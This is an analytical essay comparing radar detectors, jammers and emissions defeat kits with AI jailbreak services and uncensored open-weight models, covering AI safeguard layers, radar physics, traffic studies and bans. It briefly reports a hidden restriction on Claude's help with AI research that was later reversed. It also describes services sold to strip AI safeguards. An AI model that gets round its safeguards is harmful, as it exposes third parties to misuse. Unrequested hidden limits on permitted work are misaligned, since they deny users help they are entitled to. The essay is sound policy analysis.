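# Consumer markets for defeating safety controls, from radar detectors to AI jailbreak services

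## What a bypass product is and where it can be regulated

Some products sell because they help buyers get around measures that protect other people. Drivers in the United States can buy radar detectors, which are receivers that warn of nearby police radar. Smart Home Explorer's buyer's guide *Best Radar Detectors 2026* (2026) listed prices from about $150 to $790. Drivers buy them to save money on fines. Top Ten Reviews, a product-review site, recommended one of the more expensive models, the Escort Max 360c, to drivers with a history of traffic citations. Its manufacturer, Escort, offers to reimburse speeding tickets, but only if they came from a radar gun.

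Chatbots without content rules are also for sale. In January 2024, a subscription to Chub AI, a site for role-play with AI characters, cost as little as $5 a month, according to Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*. The site offered a brothel scenario whose characters were girls under 15. Other sellers charge by use. Alby's advertisement *AI that answers, instead of refusing* promises "no refusals, no lectures" and no policy filter, for cents per request and without an account.

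Both buyers face a safety control, which is a technical or legal measure that limits what a person can do in order to protect other people. Both pay for a bypass product, which is a device, program or service sold mainly to help its user escape a safety control. A navigation app that happens to show speed cameras is not a bypass product, because most people would want the app anyway. Nor is a tool that frees a mobile phone from one network, because that lock protects a company's revenue. Some AI restrictions are borderline cases. For example, developers have both commercial and safety reasons to block attempts to copy a model's abilities by training a rival on its answers.

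### How police radar measures speed

A speed limit deters speeding through the chance of a fine, so it depends on the police being able to measure speed. Police radar measures speed by transmitting a continuous radio wave and comparing it with the echo from a car.

Suppose the radar transmits at frequency *f* and a car approaches at speed *v*. The car is driving into the wave, so it meets the crests slightly more often than the radar sends them out, at a rate of *f*(1 + *v*/*c*), where *c* is the speed of light. It then reflects the wave while still moving forward, which crowds the crests together a second time. The echo comes back at a frequency higher than the original by very nearly

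Δ*f* = 2*vf*/*c*.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Speed-Measuring Device Specifications* (2016), a set of minimum requirements, puts K band, a common type of police radar, between 24.05 and 24.25 GHz. At the middle of that band, 24.15 GHz, the echo from a car moving at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) shifts in frequency by 2 × 26.8 × 24.15 billion ÷ 300 million, or about 4,300 hertz. That is less than two parts in ten million of the transmitted frequency. To isolate the shift, the device mixes the echo with a little of the outgoing wave. The mixture pulses at the difference between the two frequencies, and each mile per hour adds about 72 pulses a second. A car that crosses the beam at an angle produces a smaller shift, so this error always favours the driver by making the speed reading too low.

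The outgoing wave also makes radar detectors possible. The NHTSA specification allows a K-band beam to be up to 15 degrees wide, or roughly 260 feet across at 1,000 feet, which is far wider than the target car. The wave that reaches a detector directly weakens with the square of distance, while the echo, which has to travel both ways, weakens with the fourth power. A detector can therefore pick up the radar well before the radar gets a usable echo from the car, giving the driver time to brake. Researchers have since measured this reaction on real roads.

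### The layers of AI safeguards

Safeguards are measures that keep an AI system from helping with harmful requests, and most large developers use several at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of safeguards from xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. The company trains its models to decline harmful requests, adds standing instructions that enforce its refusal policy, and filters inputs and outputs when a query concerns weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

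Trained refusals are part of the model itself. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to any text. Developers have people rate sample answers, then adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. They also collect known tricks for getting around refusals and train the model to refuse despite them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters".

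Filters operate outside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its filters as separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. Requests that triggered a filter, mostly about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, went to a less capable model instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could remove this layer without retraining the model, and it gave selected cybersecurity defenders the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

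Account checks focus on who is making a request. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' controls, lists identity checks among the practices OpenAI recommends to businesses building on its models, though OpenAI does not enforce them. Anthropic keeps a record of all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A provider that finds misuse can close the account.

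A jailbreak is any way of getting an AI system to give help that its safeguards should have refused. Which safeguards apply depends on where the model runs. A provider that hosts a model can run filters and account checks on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, alter and run on their own computer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that the developer of such a model cannot control who has access to it or restrict its inputs and outputs. The download includes only the safeguards trained into the model's weights.

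OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models as following the company's safety policies "by default", but anyone who retrains the models can change that default. Before release, OpenAI built deliberately misaligned copies of the larger model and concluded that even these stayed below its threshold for high capability in biological, chemical and cyber risks. The company was in effect relying on the limits of what the model could do, since it could not rely on the refusals. A developer also cannot take back a release. Hosting sites can delete altered copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find the files elsewhere.

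### Warning, interfering and removing

A bypass product warns the user that a control is active, interferes with the control, or removes it. A product that only warns the user is harder to condemn legally than one that interferes with the control or removes it.

A radar detector warns drivers of police speed checks. It transmits nothing on purpose and does not interfere with the police equipment. AI has no close match because the two controls work differently. Speed checks are occasional, so a driver gains a great deal from knowing where they are. An AI filter examines every request and acts immediately, so a warning would add little. Users are usually notified as well. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

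A warning would be useful only where a provider hides the control, and some providers have done this. In September 2025 ChatGPT users noticed that some of their messages on emotional topics were going to a stricter model. OpenAI confirmed it, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked the chatbot about it. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. After an outcry it apologised and made the limit visible, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

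The closest equivalent to a radar detector is a browser add-on, though the resemblance is weak. ExtScope, a site that tracks browser extensions, listed about 30,000 users for *ChatGPT Degrade Checker 降级检查* in June 2026. The add-on looks for signs that ChatGPT has flagged the user's internet address as risky and switched to a weaker model. It also tracks how much of a usage allowance remains, but such allowances ration use and have little to do with safety.

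Interference is easier to match with an AI equivalent. A jammer stops a radar, laser, phone or satellite-navigation receiver from working, and a jailbreak service sells access to an AI system whose safeguards the seller has bypassed. Both leave the control in place but make it fail for the customer. A jammer can also disrupt bystanders' equipment, whereas a jailbreak service leaves the safeguards intact for the AI provider's other customers. The provider can also disable a jailbreak service for every buyer at once by closing the gap or the account the seller depends on.

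Removal is the kind of bypass with the closest parallel between vehicles and AI. In vehicles, a defeat device is a part or program that disables the emissions control or the check on the driver's attention. The best-known kind is a kit for removing emissions equipment. The AI counterpart is an uncensored model, an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Each truck needs its own kit and some hours of work, but a model altered once can be used by everyone who copies the file. Sellers such as Alby run open models on their own hardware, so customers don't have to download them.

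### Where a government can act

Governments can intervene at five points, and road law offers an example of each.

| Point | On the road | A counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Germany lets people own a radar detector but not use one in a moving vehicle | A ban on getting round a provider's safeguards |
| Possession | The Australian state of Victoria also forbids possession | A ban on keeping an uncensored model |
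| Sale | The District of Columbia forbids selling detectors | A ban on selling jailbreak services |
| Design of the control | The US agency NHTSA issues specifications for police radar | Duties on developers to assess and reduce risks |
| The harm itself | Police fine speeding drivers, with or without a detector | Prosecutors charge fraud or hacking, whatever tool the offender used |

To enforce a ban on use, police have to catch people in the act. Some forces bought detector-detectors, which find radar detectors by the faint radio signal they leak. An AI provider can detect jailbreaking more easily than a traffic officer can detect a radar detector if the request passes through the provider's own computers, but far less easily if the model runs on somebody's laptop.

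Possession is easier to prove when there is an object to find. A customer of a jailbreak service may have only a password. An uncensored model is a file, but finding it requires searching a private computer, which is much more intrusive than looking for a radar detector on a windscreen.

Sellers are fewer than buyers and have to advertise, so a ban on sale needs less policing than one aimed at buyers. It works less well against sellers abroad and free products. Many people who alter open-weight models give the altered versions away, and a law that covers only sales would not apply to them.

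Regulators can avoid having to find users and sellers by changing the design of the control. The 2016 NHTSA specification requires manufacturers of hand-held radar to offer a switch that transmits only while the officer holds it down. If the radar doesn't transmit until the car is in range, a detector has much less to pick up in advance. Governments can also leave some of this work to industry. NHTSA (2024) announced that it would stop keeping its list of approved devices and leave verification to an industry programme. For AI, the European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about developers' safety frameworks and incidents. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to say in detail what such rules had achieved. The rules can do little about model weights that are already public.

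Punishing the harm does not depend on how the offender got round the control, but it happens only after the misuse. That may be tolerable for speeding, where most offences injure no one and the police get many chances to catch a habitual offender. Punishment is a poor answer to a misuse that could injure thousands of people the first time.

The older markets are the best available evidence of how demand for AI bypass products will develop. Some of that demand comes from people the safeguards were not meant to stop. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of nuclear physics students whose search terms trip a filter, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. More precise safeguards could remove these customers' need for a bypass, but they would not reduce demand from buyers who want what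 the safeguards are meant to block. Nobody has a good count of how many buyers belong to each group.

The other question is at which of the five points regulation works. No ban or filter stops everyone, but Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, said in the same article that a lot of people will not bother with a jailbreak if it takes enough work. A bypass product lets people pay someone else to do that work. A rule works to the extent that it makes the product more expensive, riskier to buy or less reliable, and that people who give up on it then stay within the control instead of finding a substitute.

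## How radar detectors found a mass market and what they did to speeds

American police began measuring speed by radar in the late 1940s, and within about ten years drivers were building receivers to detect it. In 1958 the amateur radio magazine CQ published an article on a "Radio Speedmeter Receiver", according to Automobile and American Life's *Bill Waytena, inventor and entrepreneur, Radatron Detector* (2016). *Radar Love*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes how police that year clocked a young man named Kenneth Bressler at 37 mph in a 25 mph zone. When they stopped him, they found a radar detector in his car, a large black box with four antennas and a loudspeaker.

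The Radar Gard, an early radar detector, cost $39.95 and sold through small advertisements in magazines such as Popular Science and Ebony. A competitor, the Radar Sentry, sold 25,000 units in the six months to January 1962, by which time Chicago, the District of Columbia and Connecticut had banned it. Drivers did not yet have much to fear, though, because fines were modest and many police departments could not afford radar.

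The Fuzzbuster was the radar detector that reached a mass market. Its inventor, Dale Smith, was an Air Force research scientist in Ohio who had received a speeding ticket and believed the radar had picked up somebody else's car. He built his first detector in about 1968, according to Reason's *Spotlight* profile from around 1979. He also manufactured speed radar for the police until 1972, and in 1973 he founded Electrolert to mass-produce the Fuzzbuster.

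His timing was excellent, because in January 1974, during the first oil crisis, President Nixon signed a law that imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. People who kept driving at their usual highway speed were now breaking the law. In The Truth About Cars' *The Insider's Guide to Speed Enforcement Pt. 2*, a traffic lawyer recalls that within weeks the federal government was giving police forces large sums to buy radar guns. The new customers were ordinary motorists who now faced a lower limit and a greater chance of a fine.

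A basic Fuzzbuster radar detector cost less than two speeding tickets, according to Ratay's *Cruising Under The Radar*. Drivers bought millions of detectors during the 1970s, Palmer reported in *Gotcha* (2025), a history in Road & Track. Around 1979, Reason magazine expected the Fuzzbuster alone to bring in $100 million at retail that year, and Ratay values the whole industry at $400 million by the mid-1980s. These figures come from magazines, and sales don't show how many drivers were using a detector at any one time.

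Some drivers who could have used a radar detector refused to. Ratay's father disliked the 55 mph limit and broke it regularly, but he thought of himself as a respectable family man and did not want people to see a Fuzzbuster on his dashboard and think otherwise. That kind of embarrassment depends on other people seeing the product, and a subscription to a jailbreak service is much easier to hide.

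### The case for owning a detector

The makers sold detectors as safety equipment from the start. Advertisements for the Radar Gard promised to prevent accidents by making drivers "more speed-conscious". Electrolert later compared the Fuzzbuster's warning light to a car's taillight, since both are signals to slow down, according to The Henry Ford museum's record of the advertisement, *Fuzzbuster Radar Detector Ad, 1978* (1978).

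Smith's own argument was mostly that police radar was unreliable. He pointed out that the beam was wide enough for an officer to blame the wrong car. Radar in a moving patrol car could also give a false reading if it tracked a large truck instead of the ground. Reason's profile said about 30% of radar arrests had no valid basis, but gave no source. Officers' training on the equipment ranged from one hour to 100 hours. Smith said the Fuzzbuster gave motorists "radar parity" and let them avoid "paying for someone else's mistake".

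He also argued on principle that drivers had a right to know when the government was watching them and to receive any radio signal that reached their car. A government that outlawed receiving radar, he said, could next outlaw receiving a television channel. Later defenders of detectors added that many speed traps exist to raise money. *Radar Love* cites Randolph, Missouri, a town of 47 people that issued 3,132 traffic fines in 2009 and drew more than half of its general fund from them.

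The argument from radar errors is flawed. If radar assigns a faster car's speed to a slow car, a warning is of little use to the slow driver, who has no need to slow down. A detector mainly helps drivers whose speed the radar would have measured correctly. The argument about receiving radio signals is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone drives. Electrolert also surveyed more than 1,000 people in three cities, and its president said that detector owners distrusted radar more than other drivers did but were "no more prone to speed", a claim researchers later checked on the road.

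### Why the detector has the longer range

A detector outranges police radar because only the echo has to make the return trip, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the radar transmits with power *P* through an antenna that concentrates it by a factor *G*. At distance *R* the wave has spread over a sphere of area 4π*R*², so a detector with an antenna of area *A* collects

*P*<sub>detector</sub> = *PGA* / (4π*R*²).

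The radar has to wait for an echo. The car scatters some of the wave, and that scattered part spreads out again on the way back. If *σ* is the car's effective reflecting area and the radar's antenna also has area *A*, the radar collects

*P*<sub>echo</sub> = *PGσA* / ((4π)²*R*⁴).

The radar signal that reaches a detector in a car is stronger than the echo that returns to the radar by a factor of 4π*R*²/*σ*, where *R* is the distance between them and *σ* is the car's effective area. For a car with an effective area of 10 square metres at a distance of 300 metres, the factor is about 113,000. This is why a small, cheap receiver can detect police radar from farther away than the radar can detect the car.

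More powerful radar would not help the police. A radar with sixteen times the power can measure cars from twice as far away, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, but drivers' detectors can then pick it up from four times as far away.

The Truth About Cars says the Fuzzbuster gave drivers a quarter to half a mile of warning. At 70 mph a driver covers that in 13 to 26 seconds, which is ample time to slow to 55. Cincinnati Microwave, founded in 1976, later brought out the Escort, which could pick up the older X-band radar at twice the Fuzzbuster's distance and could also pick up the newer K band.

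Instant-on radar transmits only once the officer has a target in range, so no detector can give the first driver advance warning. Drivers farther back may still get a warning from the bursts aimed at the cars ahead, so detectors work better in traffic than on an empty road. Police also moved to a third band, Ka, which older detectors could not receive. This made many detectors obsolete and gave the industry a reason to sell their owners new ones.

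Laser guns gave drivers with detectors even less warning. Their beam is less than half a degree wide, so at 1,000 feet it covers no more than about 9 feet of road. Jones and Lacey (1997), in *The Effectiveness of Laser and Radar Based Enforcement Programs*, describe tests with sheriff's officers in South Carolina. The team first parked two cars side by side and aimed the laser at the one without a detector. In 100 attempts, the detector in the other car never sounded. In 130 trials on the road, the detector sounded 89% of the time, but usually too late to help. The driver slowed by more than 5 mph before the officer had a reading in only 9% of the trials.

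A signal that drivers can't detect in advance also has a drawback for the police. Jones and Lacey went on to compare two Iowa cities that increased speed enforcement, Dubuque with radar only and Council Bluffs with lasers only. The share of vehicles at least 5 mph over the limit fell by about 20% in Dubuque, but speeding did not fall in Council Bluffs. The comparison is rough because Council Bluffs had started with better compliance and more enforcement, and had stopped catching speeders from moving patrol cars for the test. But Jones and Lacey thought radar might deter more people because its signal spreads widely. If so, detectors were helping the police by alerting drivers to enforcement.

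### The Texas experiment

An ordinary radar gun sets off radar detectors, which complicates measuring their effect on traffic. For *The Influence of Radar Detectors on Texas Highway Traffic Speeds* (1987), Pezoldt and Brackett of the Texas Transportation Institute at Texas A&M University used radar sets tuned to a frequency that commercial detectors could not receive. The modified sets read 1.45% too high, but this did not affect the comparison because the error was the same in every measurement.

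Two unmarked cars drove along the same road about five miles apart and measured the speed of oncoming traffic with undetectable radar. The first car also carried a radar detector, and the team recorded nothing while it was picking up police radar or any other signal. The second car also transmitted a standard K-band police radar signal. Oncoming drivers therefore passed a car with no detectable radar first and the transmitting car two or three minutes later, in the same weather.

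The team took 11,437 speed readings on 46 road segments totaling 1,066 miles, all with a 55 mph limit. Most of the vehicles appear in both halves of the data.

| | No detectable signal | Detectable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, average speed | 60.3 mph | 58.5 mph |
| Trucks at 66 to 70 mph | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Trucks over 70 mph | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Passenger vehicles, average speed | 60.6 mph | 60.6 mph |
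| Passenger vehicles at 66 to 70 mph | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| Passenger vehicles over 70 mph | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Trucks reacted much more than cars. The number of trucks traveling at 66 to 70 mph fell from about 204 to about 72. The number above 70 mph fell from about 33 to about 7, which is weaker evidence because the counts are so small. The average speed of passenger vehicles did not change, and the clearest change was among the fastest of them.

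Some drivers slowed without having a detector. Some of them had probably heard a warning over citizens band (CB) radio, which truckers used to report police positions, and others had to brake because the vehicle in front did. Pezoldt and Brackett counted these as effects of detectors too, since a detector had prompted the first warning or braking. The experiment therefore measures the effect of detectors on traffic as a whole, but not how many vehicles carried them.

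### Do detectors attract speeders or create them?

The Texas figures show how drivers respond to a warning, but not how fast they would have driven if they had never bought a detector.

Two drivers might both cruise at 72 mph and drop to 58 when the alarm sounds, but have bought their detectors with different habits. One already drove at 72 and wanted to stop paying fines. This is selection, in which people who already speed are the ones who buy detectors. The other kept to 60 for fear of a ticket until the detector made it feel safe to speed up. This is inducement, in which the detector causes the speeding. The two unmarked cars would record the same speeds for both drivers. An effective ban would slow the second driver immediately, but the first might need several fines. Pezoldt and Brackett thought selection was a plausible explanation of their results but said they could not tell from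 the data.

*Radar Detectors and Speeds in Maryland and Virginia* (Ciccone, Goodson and Pollner, 1987), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Maryland, where detectors were legal, with Virginia, where they were not. On a Maryland interstate, the share of vehicles over 65 mph fell by 20% when detectable radar was on, and the share over 70 mph fell by 44%. Speeds in Virginia changed somewhat less, though the same proportion of speeding vehicles in both states reacted as if they had detectors. Ciccone and colleagues drew the bolder conclusion that detectors made American traffic faster than it would otherwise be. They may well have been right, but their evidence also came from drivers slowing down for a signal, so it has the same gap as the Texas experiment.

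A later study by the institute, *Radar detector use and speeds in Maryland and Virginia* (Freedman, Williams and colleagues, 1990), examined detector use at four rural interstate sites in the same two states. Vehicles with detectors were much more likely to be travelling at excessive speeds, and the faster a vehicle was going, the more likely it was to have one. This is hard to reconcile with Electrolert's claim that owners were no more prone to speed than anyone else. However, it does not show whether detectors led people to drive faster or faster drivers were more likely to get detectors, because either would produce the same pattern.

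NHTSA paid for a larger version of the Texas experiment. Pezoldt and Brackett (1988), in *The Impact of Radar Detectors on Highway Traffic Safety*, recorded more than 30,000 vehicles in Ohio, New York, Texas and New Mexico. On faster Texas interstates, 23% of trucks exceeded 65 mph when there was no detectable radar signal, compared with 4% when there was one. Results elsewhere were less consistent. Many of the smaller roads showed no difference, and on Ohio's fastest interstates 40% of cars exceeded 65 mph when radar was detectable, compared with 36% when it was not, which the researchers could not fully explain.

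The observers also watched how drivers reacted when radar came on without warning, because critics feared that detectors caused sudden braking. Most of those who reacted seemed only to ease off the accelerator. A very few changed lanes abruptly or braked hard, but the observers saw no collisions or near misses.

The evidence on crashes is weaker still. In a 1987 telephone survey that Pezoldt and Brackett discuss, detector users reported driving an average of 233,933 miles between accidents, about a third farther than the 174,554 miles non-users reported. But the two groups also differed in age, sex, income and annual mileage, and nobody had asked what kinds of road they used. Someone who drives long distances on interstates will have fewer crashes per mile than someone who drives around town, with or without a detector. Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute added that the survey had made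 the wrong comparison, because what matters is whether the users would have crashed less often without their detectors.

A proper test would give detectors to a random half of a group of drivers who had never owned one, then compare the two groups' later crash records. Pezoldt and Brackett considered this but judged it costly and ethically doubtful. They advised NHTSA not to fund more research, though they believed detectors did harm by weakening the impression that police might be anywhere. RADAR, Inc., the trade association for detector makers and sellers, replied, with some justification on the question of cause, that the study was inconclusive and its findings did not support the researchers' opinion.

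Radar detectors probably still lead some drivers to speed more. Speeding fell in Dubuque when drivers had more reason to expect a fine, so a device that shows them when a fine is unlikely should raise speeds. None of these studies measured the size of that effect. Similarly, a count of criminals among a jailbreak service's customers would not show how many of them would have found another way to commit the crime.

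### Decoy transmitters

A driver can rely on a detector only if an alarm usually means police are nearby and silence usually means they aren't. Instant-on radar and lasers made silence less reliable. In Texas, Pezoldt and Brackett tried to make alarms less reliable by setting them off where there were no police.

The US Federal Communications Commission did not allow unattended police radar, but it did allow garage door openers and motion detectors on the same frequencies. The team therefore built small battery-powered transmitters, each able to trigger a radar detector up to about half a mile away. They added a receiver and an audible signal because the rules barred devices in those bands that only transmitted.

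They hid 18 of these decoys along ten miles of a two-lane rural road with heavy truck traffic. The next day, with no extra police present, trucks averaged 58.2 mph inside the signal area and 61.1 mph outside it. Inside the area, 27% of trucks exceeded 60 mph, compared with 45% outside. Passenger vehicles slowed by less than 1 mph on average, too little to rule out chance.

The team planned to run the decoys for four days, but when they returned two days after the first survey, all 18 were gone, including many that were hard to see and reach. Pezoldt and Brackett presumed that one or more detector users had taken them, and found some encouragement in this because it suggested the decoys had an effect. The loss left them with a single day of data on 131 trucks.

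Kentucky had special permission to use real unmanned radar on a road with many accidents. Kentucky Transportation Research Program's *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (1988) presents unmanned radar as an alternative to banning detectors. Fewer vehicles travelled at very high speeds while the radar was on, and accidents involving trucks or speeding fell in the first year, as Pezoldt and Brackett recount. But the authorities had diverted through trucks from part of the road at about the same time, so the fall in accidents can't be attributed to the radar.

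Radar decoys stop working once drivers recognize them. *Temporal Speed Reduction Effects of Drone Radar in Work Zones* (1993) describes road-work tests in which one radar gun did not slow drivers who knew it was a decoy. Two guns worked better because drivers could not be sure that both were decoys. Trucks slowed by 3 to 6 mph in most of these tests, and the effect lasted for three hours. Cars slowed in only two of six cases.

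## Bans on radar detectors and how they were enforced

Decoy transmitters slow only drivers who have detectors, and most governments that acted tried to get rid of the detectors instead. By 1987 Virginia and six Canadian provinces had joined Connecticut and the District of Columbia in banning them, and Pezoldt and Brackett noted that legal challenges to narrowly drafted bans had mostly failed. Kentucky and Michigan applied their existing laws against police-radio scanners in cars to radar detectors, but challenges to that interpretation succeeded.

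Few other states banned radar detectors, although NHTSA recommended in 1980 that they consider bans and a national committee on traffic laws adopted a model ban in 1986. According to the detector industry's lawyers, forty states had considered and rejected a ban by the mid-1990s. Congress had also repeatedly declined to pass one.

Connecticut later dropped its ban. The Roanoke Times' *Radar-Detector Ban Proposed for Trucks* (January 1992) still listed it, but by December 1993 press reports named only Virginia and the District of Columbia. Virginia's House of Delegates narrowly rejected a repeal bill, reconsidered it, and then rejected it by a larger margin, according to Andrew Flusche's *Virginia Radar Detector Ban Still In Force*, a post on a lawyer's blog. Bans spread slightly in Canada, where only British Columbia, Alberta and Saskatchewan now allow detectors.

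### Drivers in Virginia kept their detectors

The best early test of a ban was the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 1987 comparison of Maryland and Virginia, which found that speeders in both states were equally likely to react as if they had detectors. An effective ban would have made such reactions less common in the state that had it. NHTSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Speed Control Devices* (1991) reports that when police radar came on, 11% of the vehicles going at least 62 mph in a 55 mph zone slowed by 5 mph or more. Among the tractor-trailers and similar trucks in that group, the figure was 25%.

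The comparison can't rule out a modest effect. Many vehicles on a Virginia interstate come from states where detectors are legal, and Pezoldt and Brackett knew of no useful data on speeds before and after any ban. Police officers told them that bans reduced detector use in cars but had little or no effect on truckers. Some officers also thought that a small state could not make a ban work if drivers could buy a detector across the border.

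Virginia banned the sale of radar detectors, so residents bought them by mail order or in neighbouring states, according to the Roanoke Times' *Police Device Detects Radar Detectors* (1990). Often the only penalty for a driver with a detector was a speeding ticket. Virginia law still exempts a detector that has no power source and is out of the occupants' reach. Officers who take a detector as evidence must return it afterwards. Police in Ontario, by contrast, destroyed the hundreds of detectors they seized.

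In the 1990s Virginia's transportation department bought radar decoys to slow traffic at road works, although the state had banned the detectors that decoys rely on. *A Study of the Effectiveness of Unmanned Radar* (1997), a Virginia Tech thesis, tested the method. The state police unofficially estimated that 15 to 25% of vehicles on Interstate 81 still had detectors in 1997, according to the Maryland State Highway Administration's *Use of Drone Radar in Work Zones* (2005).

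### How the federal truck ban came about

A nationwide ban would at least remove the problem of state borders. The United States adopted one only for commercial vehicles, and adopting it took more than five years. *Radio Association on Defending Airwave Rights v. United States Department of Transportation* (1995), the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld the ban, recounts the history.

In May 1988 safety groups, police agencies and insurers petitioned the Federal Highway Administration, which regulated the safety of interstate trucks and buses. The agency refused that November, saying that enforcing speed limits was up to the states. The main trucking association supported a second petition in July 1990. The petitioners cited studies showing that truckers were the most likely users of detectors, and that truckers with detectors were two to three times as likely to speed as those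 without. They also pointed out that police now had equipment that could find a detector in use.

The agency had not answered by October 1991, when Congress used a clause in a spending law to order it to publish a proposal and ask for evidence on safety, costs and operations. The agency did so in January 1992 and received 26,454 comments. Supporters of the proposal included 442 police agencies and 24 state transportation and motor vehicle departments. Truck drivers and the detector industry argued that detectors protected drivers from faulty radar and that a federal ban would infringe on states' rights. The trade association RADAR submitted a commissioned study that found no correlation between detectors and truck crashes.

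The agency more or less agreed on that last point. In April 1993 it told Congress that it could not establish a direct link between detectors and truck crashes, or show that existing state bans had clearly improved safety. In September a Senate committee said it was displeased by the delay and told the agency to find out whether trucks with detectors were overrepresented in speeding crashes. The agency sent its rule for White House review in October without doing that study, and issued it in December.

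The federal rule forbids drivers to use a radar detector in a commercial vehicle. They may not carry one either, unless it is outside the driver's compartment and they can't reach or operate it. Trucking companies may not let drivers break the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Detectors in Trucks, Buses Banned Under New Federal Rule* reported that the agency left penalties to the states and did not punish states that failed to enforce the ban.

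The trucking industry was divided. A spokesman for the American Trucking Association, which represents trucking companies, told the Deseret News that the only reason to use a detector was to break the law. The association for drivers who own their trucks called the rule a waste of time and said that nobody had shown a link between detectors and accidents. Companies and drivers had different interests, since a driver who arrives early may gain more from speeding than a company that pays for the fuel and insurance.

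### From a ban to milder crashes

The agency could not show that detectors caused crashes, so it argued that banning them would make crashes less severe. The ban would have this effect only if six things were true. The evidence in this table comes from the court's account.

| What had to be true | What the agency had to go on |
|---|---|
| Some truckers use detectors | Studies found truckers two to three times as likely as other drivers to use one |
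| Those truckers drive faster than others | In a seven-state study, 28% of trucks with detectors exceeded 65 mph, compared with 18% of trucks without |
| Speeding trucks have more severe crashes | Injuries get worse as crash speed rises |
| The ban reduces detector use | One study found detectors more common in trucks in Virginia than in Maryland; a later one found slightly lower use in states with bans |
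| Lower use reduces truck speeds | A presumption that detectors cause speeding |
| Lower speeds make crashes less severe | The same relationship between speed and injury, with no evidence on how much injuries would improve |

The fourth and fifth conditions are the weak ones. On the fourth, the agency argued that a national ban would affect truckers differently from a state ban. A trucker who could use a detector in 47 states had little reason to remove it for the few where it was illegal, but would have less reason to own one at all if it was illegal everywhere. This is plausible, though it depends on the states enforcing the rule. The fifth condition depends on whether detectors make people speed or fast drivers buy detectors. Freedman and colleagues had found 35% of tractor-trailers with detectors over 65 mph in Maryland and Virginia, compared with 15% of those without, but the speed studies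 had not settled which explanation was right.

To estimate the benefit, the agency in effect multiplied four numbers:

benefit = *N* × *s* × *d* × *m*

Here *N* is the number of truck crashes in 1990, *s* is the share in which speeding was a factor, *d* is the share of those in which the truck had a detector, and *m* is the average saving if injuries became less severe. For *m*, it assumed that every injury would drop by one level on a standard severity scale and that a third of deaths would become incapacitating injuries. It did not assume that the ban would prevent any crashes. The result was $68 million, which it put at 4.5 times the cost, implying a cost of about $15 million.

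This calculation assumes the ban would remove every detector. If half the truckers had kept theirs, the benefit would have been $34 million. By the agency's figures, the ban would still have covered its costs with only 22% of the predicted benefit, but those costs left out state spending on enforcement. The agency also offset the manufacturers' losses with the extra sales they could expect from making detector-detectors for the police.

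In 1991, NHTSA reported to Congress on whether trucks should have to carry devices that limit or record their speed. It found that only about 30 of the 4,063 tractor-trailers and similar trucks in fatal crashes each year were travelling above 70 mph, and it advised against a mandate. This suggests that the number of relevant crashes was small, although a detector ban could also affect trucks going 62 mph in a 55 mph zone, so the two estimates don't cover the same crashes. Still, within three years the same department concluded that truck speeding was too minor a cause of crashes to justify speed limiters but serious enough to justify a ban on detectors. The main difference was probably that the ban cost truck owners almost nothing.

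### Why the court upheld it

RADAR and a truck driver asked the Sixth Circuit to strike down the rule. The court had to decide only whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgment, which is a much easier test for a regulator to pass than showing that the ban would work.

The challengers mainly argued that the agency had never found that detectors caused crashes. The court answered that the law did not require such a finding. Congress had told the agency to protect drivers' health and increase compliance with traffic laws, and a rule meant to reduce injuries served both aims. The judges accepted the agency's lack of evidence for its assumption that injuries would drop by one level, because Congress had not wanted difficulties in measuring benefits to block safety rules.

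The challengers also argued that crashes come from differences in speed, so slowing only the trucks would make roads more dangerous. The agency replied that research on this was divided. The court also noted that this argument undermined the challengers' case, since a ban could slow trucks only if detectors had been helping truckers to speed.

The court also rejected the remaining objections. Congress had ordered a proposal but had not dictated the result. The agency had explained that it changed its mind after 1988 because the comments persuaded it that the problem was national. Treating trucks differently from cars was reasonable because a heavy truck does more damage in a crash.

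A regulator with a broad safety mandate could therefore ban a bypass product based on reasonable inferences, without proof that it had caused harm. The ruling is much weaker evidence of what a regulator without that mandate could do.

### What the ban did to use

*Radar detector use in trucks in 17 states* (Teed and Williams, 1990) measured how common detectors were before the ban. Teed and Williams drove a van below the truck speed limit on interstates and checked the trucks around them with a detector-detector. At least 59% of tractor-trailers had a radar detector in use, ranging from 39% in California to 69% in Oklahoma. Half of the trucks carrying hazardous materials also had one in use. The Los Angeles Times reported that a 1992 survey in seven eastern states, where use was lower, found detectors in 40% of tractor-trailers and 4% of cars.

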